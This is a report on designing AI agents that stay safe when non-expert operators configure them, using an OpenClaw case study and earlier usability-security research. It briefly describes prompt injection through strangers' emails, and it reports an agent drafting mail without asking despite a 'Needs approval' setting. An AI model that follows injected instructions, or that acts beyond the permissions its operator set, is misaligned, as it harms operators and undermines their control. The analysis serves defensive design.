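# Designing AI agents that stay safe when the person deploying them is not an expert

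## How an agent's safety comes to depend on its operator

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by operating other software. A chatbot can explain how to chase an overdue invoice, while an agent can open the accounts, find the invoice, write to the customer and note the reply. How much damage an agent can do depends partly on the model and partly on the passwords, access rights and network settings its operator chose when installing it. The operator is the person who installs, configures or supervises the agent. Operators now include shopkeepers and office managers as well as engineers, and many have no training in computer security. Keeping an agent safe in their hands requires both engineering and predicting which settings they will choose.

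### How an agent acts

A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can use, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a command on the operator's computer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle of tool use. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each, then produces a structured request, for instance to search the mailbox for the word "invoice". The model cannot access the mailbox itself, so a surrounding program, the host, carries out the request. The host attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to the mail service who is asking. The results come back as text, and the model uses them to choose the next step.

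Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether the request may go ahead. A credential provides only authentication. A mail service can use a valid token to identify the account, but not to detect that the agent is about to delete last week's messages when the account's owner wanted a summary of them. Allowing the agent to read messages but not delete them requires permissions, each of which lets the agent take a kind of action or reach a resource.

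The operator sets most of the agent's limits in advance by deciding who may give it commands, which credentials it holds, what it may do without asking, and what can reach it over the network. In a large company, a technical department makes these decisions for the people who use the agent, but in a small one, the same person often makes the decisions and uses the agent, and nobody else reviews the settings.

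### One owner and four settings

A hypothetical bakery owner with six employees could use the package described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business*, which connects Claude models to services including Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, PayPal and the accounting program QuickBooks. Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* describes how an agent could help her prepare payroll. The agent reads the bank balance, open invoices and incoming PayPal payments, forecasts cash for 30 days, and drafts a reminder to each late customer in a tone suited to that customer's payment history. The owner reviews the forecast and approves each draft before it goes out. This is a cautious way to start, but she can still end up using the agent with far less caution.

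An agent that reads its owner's email can take commands from strangers, though the owner may assume that only she gives them. Anybody with her address can send a message telling the agent to forward the customer list, and the agent may do it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way round authorisation, because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the authority its owner gave it.

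Mistakes with credentials are harder to notice. An agent that prepares payroll reminders needs to read mail and write drafts. Mail services grant access through scopes, which are named bundles of permissions attached to a credential. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do, but the operator may never get that choice. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted read-only access and found that signing in worked only after granting full permission. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential added scopes for modifying and composing mail, and that Google refused the sign-in if the person declined them. To avoid this, the user had to build a custom credential by hand, with the right web addresses, a client ID and a secret. One thread doesn't show how common the problem is, but in this product,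 limiting access took more expertise than granting all of it. Google's warning category would not have helped much either, because Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists read-only mail access alongside the scope that opens the whole mailbox.

Anthropic tells customers that existing permissions still apply, so an employee who cannot see a file today cannot see it through Claude. That limits employees, but it limits the owner very little because her account has access to everything in the business. Her PayPal connection also covers refunds and disputes, which are unnecessary for payroll planning.

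Owners tend to let an agent do more without asking as time passes. Anthropic lets the owner approve a plan first or, when she is ready, let the agent do the whole task on its own. After the agent has written thirty good reminders, she can reasonably stop reading them, and then nobody will notice if an injected instruction shapes the next one.

Who can connect to an agent over the network matters most when people install the agent themselves. Such an agent often has a control page, which should accept connections only from the machine it runs on. An owner who wants to check the agent from her phone may change one setting and open the page to the whole internet. This happened with many installations of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

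These settings are hard to judge one at a time because their risks combine. An injected instruction can do little through an agent that can only read mail, and a payment credential is less dangerous if the owner really does look at each payment. But if an agent reads strangers' mail, holds the payment credential and never asks for approval, an injected instruction could make it send a payment that the owner hasn't reviewed. The owner can end up with such an agent after three changes that each looked reasonable.

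Even people who work in software can have only a partial understanding of what their agents do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, file changes and logs. They were less sure what data the agent used and what it did out of view.

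### Three principles from 1975

Computer scientists worked on much of this problem long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, three of which are directly relevant to untrained operators.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless listed conditions are met. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. The principle makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake usually causes a refusal, and somebody complains the same day. If it allows everything except a list of exclusions, a forgotten exclusion permits access that should be blocked, and normal use may never reveal it. An inexperienced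 operator will make both kinds of mistake and will have trouble finding the second kind.

Least privilege means every program and user gets only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accident or error, so it applies even when nobody is attacking. For the bakery, it means a mail credential that cannot delete messages and a payment credential that cannot issue refunds.

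Psychological acceptability means that the interface should be easy enough for people to apply the protection routinely and correctly, and that the mechanism should work the way they expect. This principle is in some tension with the other two. Least privilege, applied strictly, requires dozens of fine distinctions that somebody has to make. An agent with no access by default cannot do its job when first deployed, and an impatient operator may respond by granting it everything at once. A design can therefore satisfy the first two principles and still leave most of its operators exposed.

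### A yardstick for comparing designs

What matters, then, is how much harm a design leads to across the settings that people really choose. One can write this as a sum:

expected harm = Σ p(c) × h(c)

Here c is a configuration (one complete set of choices), p(c) is the share of operators who run it, and h(c) is the average harm it causes each of them over a period such as a year. The sum runs over every configuration in use, including those the manual warns against.

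Designers can lower the total in three ways. The first is to move operators from one configuration to another, typically by changing the default. Moving a share d of operators from configuration a to b lowers the total by d × (h(a) − h(b)). The second is to make a dangerous configuration unreachable, which sets its p(c) to zero. The effect on the total then depends on which configurations those operators use instead, and the total can rise if they choose a more harmful one. The third is to reduce the harm a configuration can do, for instance with a spending limit. Cutting h(c) by k lowers the total by p(c) × k, and the operator doesn't need to understand anything for this to work.

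Suppose a product allows three configurations. In "tight", the agent reads mail and writes drafts, and the average loss is $10 a year. In "ask first", it can also send mail and issue refunds after approval, and the average loss is $100 a year. In "open", it does all this without approval, and the average loss is $2,000 a year. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Design | Tight | Ask first | Open | Expected loss per operator |
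|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original product | 20% | 50% | 30% | $652 |
| "Tight" becomes the default | 60% | 25% | 15% | $331 |
| "Open" removed; its users move to "ask first" | 20% | 80% | none | $82 |
| "Open" removed; 5% of operators turn to a workaround that costs $5,000 | 20% | 75% | none | $327 |
| Refund limit cuts the loss in "open" to $400 | 20% | 50% | 30% | $172 |
| Same limit, but twice as many people choose "open" | 10% | 30% | 60% | $271 |

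In the original product, the "open" setting accounts for $600 of the $652 loss. A company that tested only its recommended setting, "ask first", would report a loss of $100 and miss most of the problem. Halving the harm in "ask first" through better prompts would save just $25. Removing the dangerous option may no longer be the best design if a few operators work around it, and a safety limit loses some of its value if it leads people to take more risks. Both effects depend on how people behave, so it is important to run experiments with real operators.

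Expected harm does not measure usefulness. An agent that can do nothing has an expected harm of zero, so comparing designs also requires counting the useful work each one prevents.

### What permission systems offer

To apply the yardstick, we need to know which configurations products offer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents. They left out systems that impose one policy on every customer, because the right policy varies from person to person. For example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines is too strict for someone using a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport online.

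Michael and Roesner sorted the proposals by how the user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules, and how it enforces those rules while the agent runs. Six proposals let people write a policy in ordinary language. Others use phone-style menus ("always", "once", "never"), labels for public and private data, or structured rules, and one accepts program code. Five require no policy from the user, and a model predicts one from the task. In nine systems the user's policy and the internal rules are the same. The others translate the policy into internal rules, often using a model. To enforce the rules, some systems rely on a model's judgement, while twelve use deterministic checks, which apply a fixed rule the same way each time. Michael and Roesner count asking the user as deterministic too.

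The bakery owner faces a trade-off when her instructions are turned into rules. She can easily write "never send money without asking me", but a model then has to translate the sentence, and she has no practical way to check the translation. Using a precise rule language would remove that uncertainty, but she lacks the skill to do so. Michael and Roesner found that twelve proposals kept the user's effort low, eleven relied on formal specifications and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

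In May and June 2026, the two researchers tried four commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found few options between laborious approval prompts and opaque automated review. In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to grant it in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and the agent opened Gmail freely. Codex had a clearly marked setting for automated review, in which a model decides whether an action may run. The setting was off by default, but it applied to a whole session rather than to individual tools.

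Claude's chatbot produced the most awkward result. Its settings were "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. An unsent draft does little harm, but an operator who picked the cautious setting was running a different configuration from the one on the screen, and safety depends on the one actually running. Since all five products are closed and change often, the study is best read as a record of what a careful user could see that summer.

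People stop reading prompts that appear often. Operators of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve the great majority of its prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. This warning counts against two of the 21 proposals, which turn a user's past answers into policy and provide no way to undo the change.

### How many organisations check first

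There is less evidence on what operators actually choose. For Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026*, Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions before deployment. The rest had done a partial review or none. Press summaries apply the 43% to organisations with AI agents, but the question covered AI tools such as Microsoft's Copilot more broadly, including ones that mostly search and summarise.

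Syskit sells software for governing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from alarming results. But respondents were describing their own work and had little reason to understate how thorough they had been. They were also specialists at organisations large enough to employ them.

Poireault reports that in the same survey, 91% of respondents were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could access, while 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Another 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, as the bakery owner does when she signs in with her own account.

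## What encryption software, phones, browsers and cloud storage showed about security choices

Syskit's respondents described their own habits. Older technologies offer more direct evidence, because researchers have watched people encrypt email, install phone apps and respond to browser warnings since the late 1990s. That software didn't pursue goals by itself as an agent does, so nobody should expect the same percentages for agents, but the reasons people made mistakes are more likely to carry over.

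### Encrypting an email in 1999

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. They picked it because its interface was good by ordinary standards, with clear buttons and icons, and because its makers advertised it as accessible to novices. If people failed with it, a generally clumsy interface was unlikely to be the reason.

PGP gives each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key, which the owner keeps secret, can decrypt it. A sender therefore has to get a colleague's public key before sending them an encrypted message.

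The twelve participants all used email regularly, but before the test none could explain the difference between the two kinds of key. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign who had to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five team members. They had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a researcher posing as the team answered their emails. Only four managed to send the team a correctly encrypted message, two of them after fairly explicit hints. Seven first encrypted the message with only their own public key, so none of the recipients could read it. Three sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two noticed at once, but the third appeared to believe that the program had encrypted the message automatically.

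Twelve people are too few to establish a failure rate, since four successes among them are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 10% and 65%. The paper's account of why security is hard to design for is more durable. People's main goal is to send email, so they put off learning about security or assume that it is working. Abstract rules about who may access what are intuitive to programmers but to few other people. Software can't easily warn about a wrong setting, because the right one depends on what the user wants. An attacker needs only one mistake, and mistakes are hard to undo because nobody can be sure that a briefly exposed secret went unread.

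All of this applies to the bakery owner, who installed an agent to get her invoices paid. The agent's software cannot determine whether she meant to let it issue refunds. Whitten and Tygar call security software usable if people reliably know which security tasks they have to do, can work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. An agent could be very easy to use and still fail the first three of these conditions.

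### Android's permission screen

Phones brought security decisions to many more people. In early versions of Android, a person installing an app saw a list of the permissions it requested and could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of that screen. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and watched 25 other users choose and install apps on their own phones. They didn't tell those 25 that the study was about security, to avoid prompting unusual caution.

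In both studies, 17% of participants looked at the permissions during an installation. In the observed group, 42% did not know that the screen listed permissions. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The marking was strict, and about half of all answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea, though a rough idea could mislead them. For example, Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those asked thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% knew that it could place calls.

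Felt and colleagues also asked the observed group whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. A list of permissions shows only what an app can do, so to conclude that an app can't send texts, a person has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Owners who connect an agent to a mail account face the same problem. An owner who reads that the agent may "manage drafts" can't tell whether it can also send them unless she knows how the mail service divides up its permissions.

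Some people had stopped reading permission warnings, which about 90% of apps triggered. Of the ten participants who knew about the warning screen but ignored it, three volunteered that they used to look at it. One woman had stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it.

Self-reports were also unreliable. In the survey, 57% claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the observed group (five people) could give details, and two of those five understood permissions very poorly. This gap is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people or companies how cautious they are.

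Other researchers had proposed letting users grant or refuse each permission separately. Felt and colleagues advised against this until people understood permissions better, because they thought it would add decisions without adding control. They did not test this judgement, but it is a serious objection to giving an untrained operator forty switches in the name of least privilege. They were more hopeful about the fifth of participants who did notice and understand permissions, since these people could warn others in app reviews. Reviews would help less with agents, because the danger often lies in the combination of accounts and settings that one owner has chosen, which no reviewer sees.

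### Browser warnings

By 2013, many security specialists believed that users ignored warnings whatever designers did. Much of the evidence came from laboratory studies, and in one of them more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) instead analysed about 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed during normal browsing in May and June 2013 to users who had agreed to share statistics.

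The study measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site. Malware and phishing warnings appeared for sites on a list kept by Google, nearly all of which were dangerous. Certificate warnings were more ambiguous. They appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or only that the site's owner set up the server badly.

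| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six kinds of warning most of the time. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which people dismissed more than twice as often as Firefox's.

Akhawe and Felt doubted that the number of clicks explained much of that gap. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome one, but Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's and people still dismissed it more often. Part of the gap came from differences in which warnings were counted. Chrome did not let users continue to certain important sites with faulty certificates, so its figures left out the warnings that people were most likely to obey. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's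 exceptions, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on each visit. Someone who turned back from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Technical skill also did not seem to make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no protection against phishing. People using Chrome's daily test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the standard version. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt assumed, without checking, that users of test versions were more skilled.

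*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google's designers then tried to fix Chrome's certificate warning. The designers wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back. They replaced the technical text with a short, plain message, made the button for leaving the site bright blue, and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

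To separate the effects of wording and layout, the researchers randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different warnings and recorded roughly 4,500 instances of each. With the old text and layout, users turned back 30.9% of the time. The new text raised this to 32.1% in the old layout and 58.3% in the new one, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% months later, which makes novelty an unlikely explanation.

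People understood the new warning text only slightly better than the old. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on their computer or have the email read by a hacker. With the new text, 49.2% chose the correct answer, the hacker, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text but no better than guessing. Most people also thought more data was at risk than actually was.

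These results show that warnings can be useful and that a designer can change behaviour without teaching anyone anything. In the expected-harm sum, the redesign moved about a quarter of decisions from one option to another. Nobody knows how much harm that prevented, because the browser's statistics did not distinguish real attacks from badly configured servers.

Chrome's designers could push everyone towards the same button because leaving a website is nearly always safe and usually only a minor inconvenience. Agent designers often can't do the same. When an agent asks whether to refund a customer, refusing may be a mistake, and the designer doesn't know which answer is right. Most Chrome users also saw at most one certificate warning a month, while an agent may ask for approval many times in an afternoon. Researchers need separate experiments to learn how people respond to an agent's prompts.

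### Granting access by using it

Another approach is to remove the permission prompt. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed treating a person's press of an app's camera button as permission to use the camera. The press already shows that she wants to take a picture, so a separate prompt gives the system no new information, and she learns to dismiss prompts.

In their design, the camera button belongs to the operating system, and the app only reserves a place for it on the screen. When the user presses it, the system gives the app access to the camera for that picture. Similarly, the user chooses a document in a window whose contents the app cannot read, and the app receives only that document. Both methods apply the principle of least privilege without requiring the user to know about it.

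The system has to make sure that the user pressed the button and meant to. It activates a button only when the button is opaque and completely visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app can't cover it with a false label or slide it under a moving finger. It also accepts input only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, so that an app can't press the button itself.

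Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps to see how many could work this way. Android gave those apps permanent access to everything on their permission lists, yet 91 of them needed access only in direct response to something the user did. With further techniques for scheduled tasks and for displaying information, only five needed full permanent access. The design would also have prevented 36 of 44 known Chrome vulnerabilities of the relevant type, and 25 of 26 in Firefox. A survey of 186 people, most of them men, suggested that the design largely matched what users wanted. Most believed apps could use the camera or send texts only when the user pressed the relevant button. Most thought apps could use their location at other times too, but should not be able to. The evaluation did not include months of everyday use, and a malicious app could still trick users into granting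 access, for example by using real location buttons as the circles in a game of noughts and crosses.

For agents, the larger difficulty is that the operator is often absent. When the bakery owner types "remind everyone who is late" and goes back to the ovens, she has stated a purpose but hasn't selected any invoice, customer or mailbox. Somebody or something still has to work out which resources the task requires. Even on phones, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends authorising an app's background activity separately from the access that users trigger themselves. Agents that operate a screen create a further problem because they click on the operator's behalf, while the design relies on clicks coming from a person.

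It can still help with whatever the owner can point to. She could share only the spreadsheet of open invoices instead of connecting her whole drive.

### Changing the default

Most people never see a prompt about a product's default settings. MongoDB, a database program that developers install on their own servers, is a well-known example of the harm that can follow. At the end of 2016, attackers began logging in to MongoDB databases that were open to the internet, wiping them and leaving ransom notes. They hit more than 33,000 databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. A January 2017 scan reported in Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them held to ransom. Security Affairs' *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* describes gangs replacing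 each other's notes, so victims could not tell whom to pay.

The company changed the default that year. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) explains that the server would now accept connections only from the machine it ran on, unless the operator configured it otherwise. The change appeared in test version 3.5.7 and then in the production release, 3.6. It is a classic example of a fail-safe default, because an operator who needs outside access and forgets to configure it gets the message "Connection refused" and looks for the reason.

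There is no good measurement of how many databases this protected, and the history before 2017 shows why it is hard to measure. Many ready-made MongoDB packages already accepted only local connections by early 2015, SecurityWeek reported, yet students at Saarland University had just found nearly 40,000 exposed databases. John Matherly, founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted nearly 30,000 in July 2015 and about 5,000 more that December.

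Matherly was surprised by the increase and offered two explanations. In BetaNews' *Security researcher finds 685TB of unprotected MongoDB data*, he suggested that people might be upgrading the program but keeping their old, insecure configuration files. Security Affairs reported the other possibility, that many people running new versions were deliberately changing the safe default. If old files are the problem, the default is sound but came too late for existing installations. If operators are overriding the default, it blocks something they need, and the designer has to give them a safe way to do it. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid* provides some evidence for old installations, as it found 40% of the exposed databases running a very old version, but nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed.

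Counting exposed databases before and after a switch to a safer default would not show whether the default worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 databases exist and 30% of them are open to the internet. Over the next year, people install another 20,000 under the safer default, and only 5% of these are open. The default has cut the risk for new installations by five-sixths, yet the number of open databases has risen from 30,000 to 31,000 because nobody reconfigured the old ones. Internet scans usually count the open databases and miss those they cannot reach. A proper test would need the age and configuration history of each installation, as well as the number of installations that scanners cannot see.

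The new default restricted which machines could connect, but it still didn't make operators set a password. According to a request to improve MongoDB's upgrade instructions, they explained how to restore network access without first telling readers to turn on authentication. An operator who followed them could be as exposed as before. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a large 2020 study of NoSQL databases, still describes default configurations that grant access without authentication. Shadowserver's *Open MongoDB Report*, a service that identifies MongoDB databases reachable from the internet, was still running at the end of 2025.

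Amazon made a comparable change to S3, its cloud storage service, where customers keep files in containers called buckets. Companies had repeatedly exposed private data by making buckets public. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default, and customers who want to publish files have to remove the block. Buckets created earlier kept their settings. Here too, there appears to be no good public data that compares exposure before and after the change and separates new buckets from old ones. The case for both changes is therefore based mostly on strong reasoning about how people make mistakes, with very little support from measured results.

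Safe defaults limit an agent's usefulness more than a database's. A database that accepts connections only from its own machine is still useful to a developer whose website runs there, and a private bucket can still store files. An agent that can't reach the mail or the accounts is of no use to the bakery, so every owner will loosen some restriction in the first hour. Safe defaults should work best for settings that few owners need to change, such as who can open the agent's control page. For other settings, safety depends largely on what happens when the owner starts granting access.

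### Professionals make these mistakes too

Leaving the settings to experts would not prevent all mistakes, because experts also misconfigure systems. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues interviewed six professional administrators and then surveyed 221 current and former ones in the summer of 2017. Of those surveyed, 76.9% said they had misconfigured a system in a way that affected security. When given a list of twelve specific mistakes, such as late updates or faulty firewall rules, 88.7% admitted to at least one. The average respondent had made more than four of the twelve and had come across more than eight. Almost a third said one of their mistakes had led to a security incident.

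Novices would recognize the reasons they gave. When asked what caused the misconfigurations they had encountered, 79% named a lack of knowledge, and the most common technical factor was the use of defaults. One interviewee said that getting a new system to work usually matters more than finding out which settings make it secure. Another had misconfigured a firewall soon after leaving school, exposing a hospital's internal systems. He had little training, and his manager expected him to figure things out.

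The survey covers whole careers and has no comparison group of amateurs, so it can't show how much expertise helps. Expertise probably helps a good deal, since the respondents so often blamed ignorance. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through professional mailing lists and blogs, and nearly half worked in Germany. Even if the true figures were much lower, a company could not assume that hiring an administrator had solved the problem.

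The workplace causes respondents named most often were sole responsibility (77%) and insufficient quality assurance (73%). Dietrich and colleagues recommend that a second person check sensitive changes, especially those made by junior staff. The bakery owner has sole responsibility and no colleague to ask, so any second check on her settings has to come from the product.

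## OpenClaw: a powerful agent installed by the general public

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers, usually with nobody to check their settings. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot. The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, tracked its growth from around 1,000 visible installations to over 21,000 in less than a week (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that within four months of launch it had more than 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a record for the site.

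### How the gateway works

The core of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the owner's computer or a rented server. The owner writes to her agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another chat service. The gateway checks whether the sender may give commands, then passes the message to a language model along with the earlier conversation and the agent's saved notes. The gateway runs any tools the model calls and sends the answer back to the chat.

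The tools can read and write files, run commands, operate a web browser and send messages. Owners can add skills, which are packages of instructions that anyone can publish in a store called ClawHub. The gateway can also start the agent on a schedule, so it may act while its owner is asleep.

Owners manage all this from a control page in the browser. Logging in usually requires a token, which works like a long random password. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* says that anyone who holds this token has the owner's full authority, and that a program that asks for narrower rights still gets full access. If the bakery owner gave her token to an employee so that he could check tomorrow's orders, he could also change the agent's settings and use every account connected to it.

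### Why people without training installed it

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many early operators had technical training. Zheng and colleagues cite a March 2026 news report on people in China making money from the OpenClaw craze as evidence that many had none. OpenClaw's appeal is easy to understand, since it connected to email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery, and took instructions in chat apps that people already used.

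OpenClaw had also become easier to install. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists a quick-start option that installs the gateway automatically and new guides, added in late January, for running it on rented servers, including a one-click method. People could now get an agent running without learning much about servers, but they still had to decide who could reach it and what it could do.

In January, the project added a security checkpoint to setup and then strengthened the wording of its warning, according to its release notes. Even OpenClaw's creator says it isn't safe for everyone, Cruz notes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report for the security company Bitsight. But the project has kept making OpenClaw more accessible. A July 2026 release reworked setup and brought major updates to the official phone and Mac apps, according to OpenClaw (2026).

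### How gateways became reachable from the internet

Internet scanners can't detect a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators made gateways reachable in several ways, and some operators probably did so without realising it.

The simplest option was to change the network setting. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* attributes many of these choices to convenience. Sometimes the operator had a stronger reason than that. Setup instructions from Kunpeng, a Huawei computing platform, recommend the local setting but warn that it disables features on chat services such as Feishu and WeChat, because these services deliver messages by connecting to the gateway. An operator who installed OpenClaw to use it through one of them would have to give up either the safe setting or the features she installed it for.

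Other operators left the setting alone but put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside connections and passes them to a local program. Every visitor could then appear to be connecting from the gateway's own machine. Because the gateway gave local visitors special trust, strangers could get in even with the safe network setting. The developers changed how the gateway identified local visitors in version 2026.1.24-3.

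Containers, which package a program with its own small, separate network, created a third route to exposure. A gateway that listens only locally inside a container can't receive connections forwarded from the computer outside it, so OpenClaw's container setup makes the gateway listen on every network interface. Someone still has to forward a port, which is a numbered channel for connections, before the gateway can be reached from the internet. But in Docker, the most common container software, forwarded ports can bypass the user's existing firewall rules. OpenClaw's documentation provides more than a dozen lines of extra firewall configuration for this problem, which few beginners would know to look for, and warns that naming the wrong network interface can silently disable a rule.

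### Was the default to blame?

Some security reports blamed the product, saying that its gateway listened on every network interface by default. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, relays a complaint from the security company SecurityScorecard about "convenience-first defaults". The project says the gateway listens only locally by default, except in containers. As with MongoDB, which account is correct determines whether the remedy is a new default or a safer way to override the existing one.

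The evidence supports the project's claim that OpenClaw is local by default on ordinary computers. Censys, which had no reason to defend OpenClaw, described the default as local on 31 January, in the same article that reported the exposed installations. A GitLab security advisory covering versions up to 2026.2.9, a Datawhale community tutorial, and the current documentation all describe the same default. Zheng and colleagues later installed OpenClaw on one Linux and one Windows machine, and both gateways listened only locally before anyone adjusted them.

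OpenClaw's *Security* says that container images listen more widely as a deliberate exception. It's unclear when the exception began, though version 2026.2.1 made containers start the gateway automatically. The changelog shows that two smaller components, a page for content written by the agent and a receiver for Telegram messages, listened on every interface until February. A researcher who found either one open could reasonably have described OpenClaw as open by default.

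Other defaults were weaker than the network setting, and the project changed several of them within six weeks.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2026.1.8 | Unknown people who message the agent get a pairing code. Before this, an agent with no list of allowed senders could be open to anyone. |
| 2026.1.10 | The setup process turns on token login, even for local use. |
| 2026.1.24-3 | The gateway handles connections through a reverse proxy more strictly. |
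| 2026.1.29 | The option to run without any login disappears. |
| After 2026.2.6 | The content page and Telegram receiver listen only locally. |
| 2026.2.19 | The gateway creates a token at startup if none exists. Owners can again choose to have no login, for local use. |

On an ordinary computer, a gateway became reachable because somebody changed a setting, added a proxy or followed instructions to do so. In a container, the default setting was partly responsible. No published count separates the two groups, so how much each contributed to the exposure is unknown. Censys found that at least 30% of the installations were on Alibaba Cloud servers, though it cautioned that its scanners might detect installations on some networks better than on others. The same mistake is more dangerous on a rented server, which often has a public internet address, than on a home computer, which usually sits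 behind a router that blocks incoming connections.

### What the scans counted

Published counts of exposed installations range from about 21,000 to 250,000, partly because they measure different things.

| Installations | Date in 2026 | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys: control pages whose title contained one of the two older product names |
| More than 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight: installations observed over the whole period |
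| 40,214 | Early February | SecurityScorecard: first count of internet-facing installations |
| More than 135,000 | By 12 February | SecurityScorecard: updated count |
| 63,070 | 31 March | Censys: installations confirmed as live |

Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any installation that already used the OpenClaw name. There can't have been many, since the version that renamed the program came out only one day earlier. Bitsight counted over almost two weeks, so its total can include installations that were never online at the same time.

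SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) covered SecurityScorecard's first count on 9 February. Constantinescu describes the higher figure as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. People are unlikely to have installed and exposed 95,000 more agents in a few hours. A more plausible explanation is a wider search, or a running total that grew as scans came in.

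The March figure is the most recent dated count available. longform.social presents it as a fall of roughly 53% from February's peak, but the March count came from Censys and the February count from SecurityScorecard. Censys's March count was almost three times its January count, but Censys may have changed its method in between. Neither comparison is reliable, so it isn't clear whether exposure rose or fell that spring. An even larger figure, 250,586, comes from a public list described in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*. The list records whether each entry is active, so its total isn't necessarily the number online at one moment.

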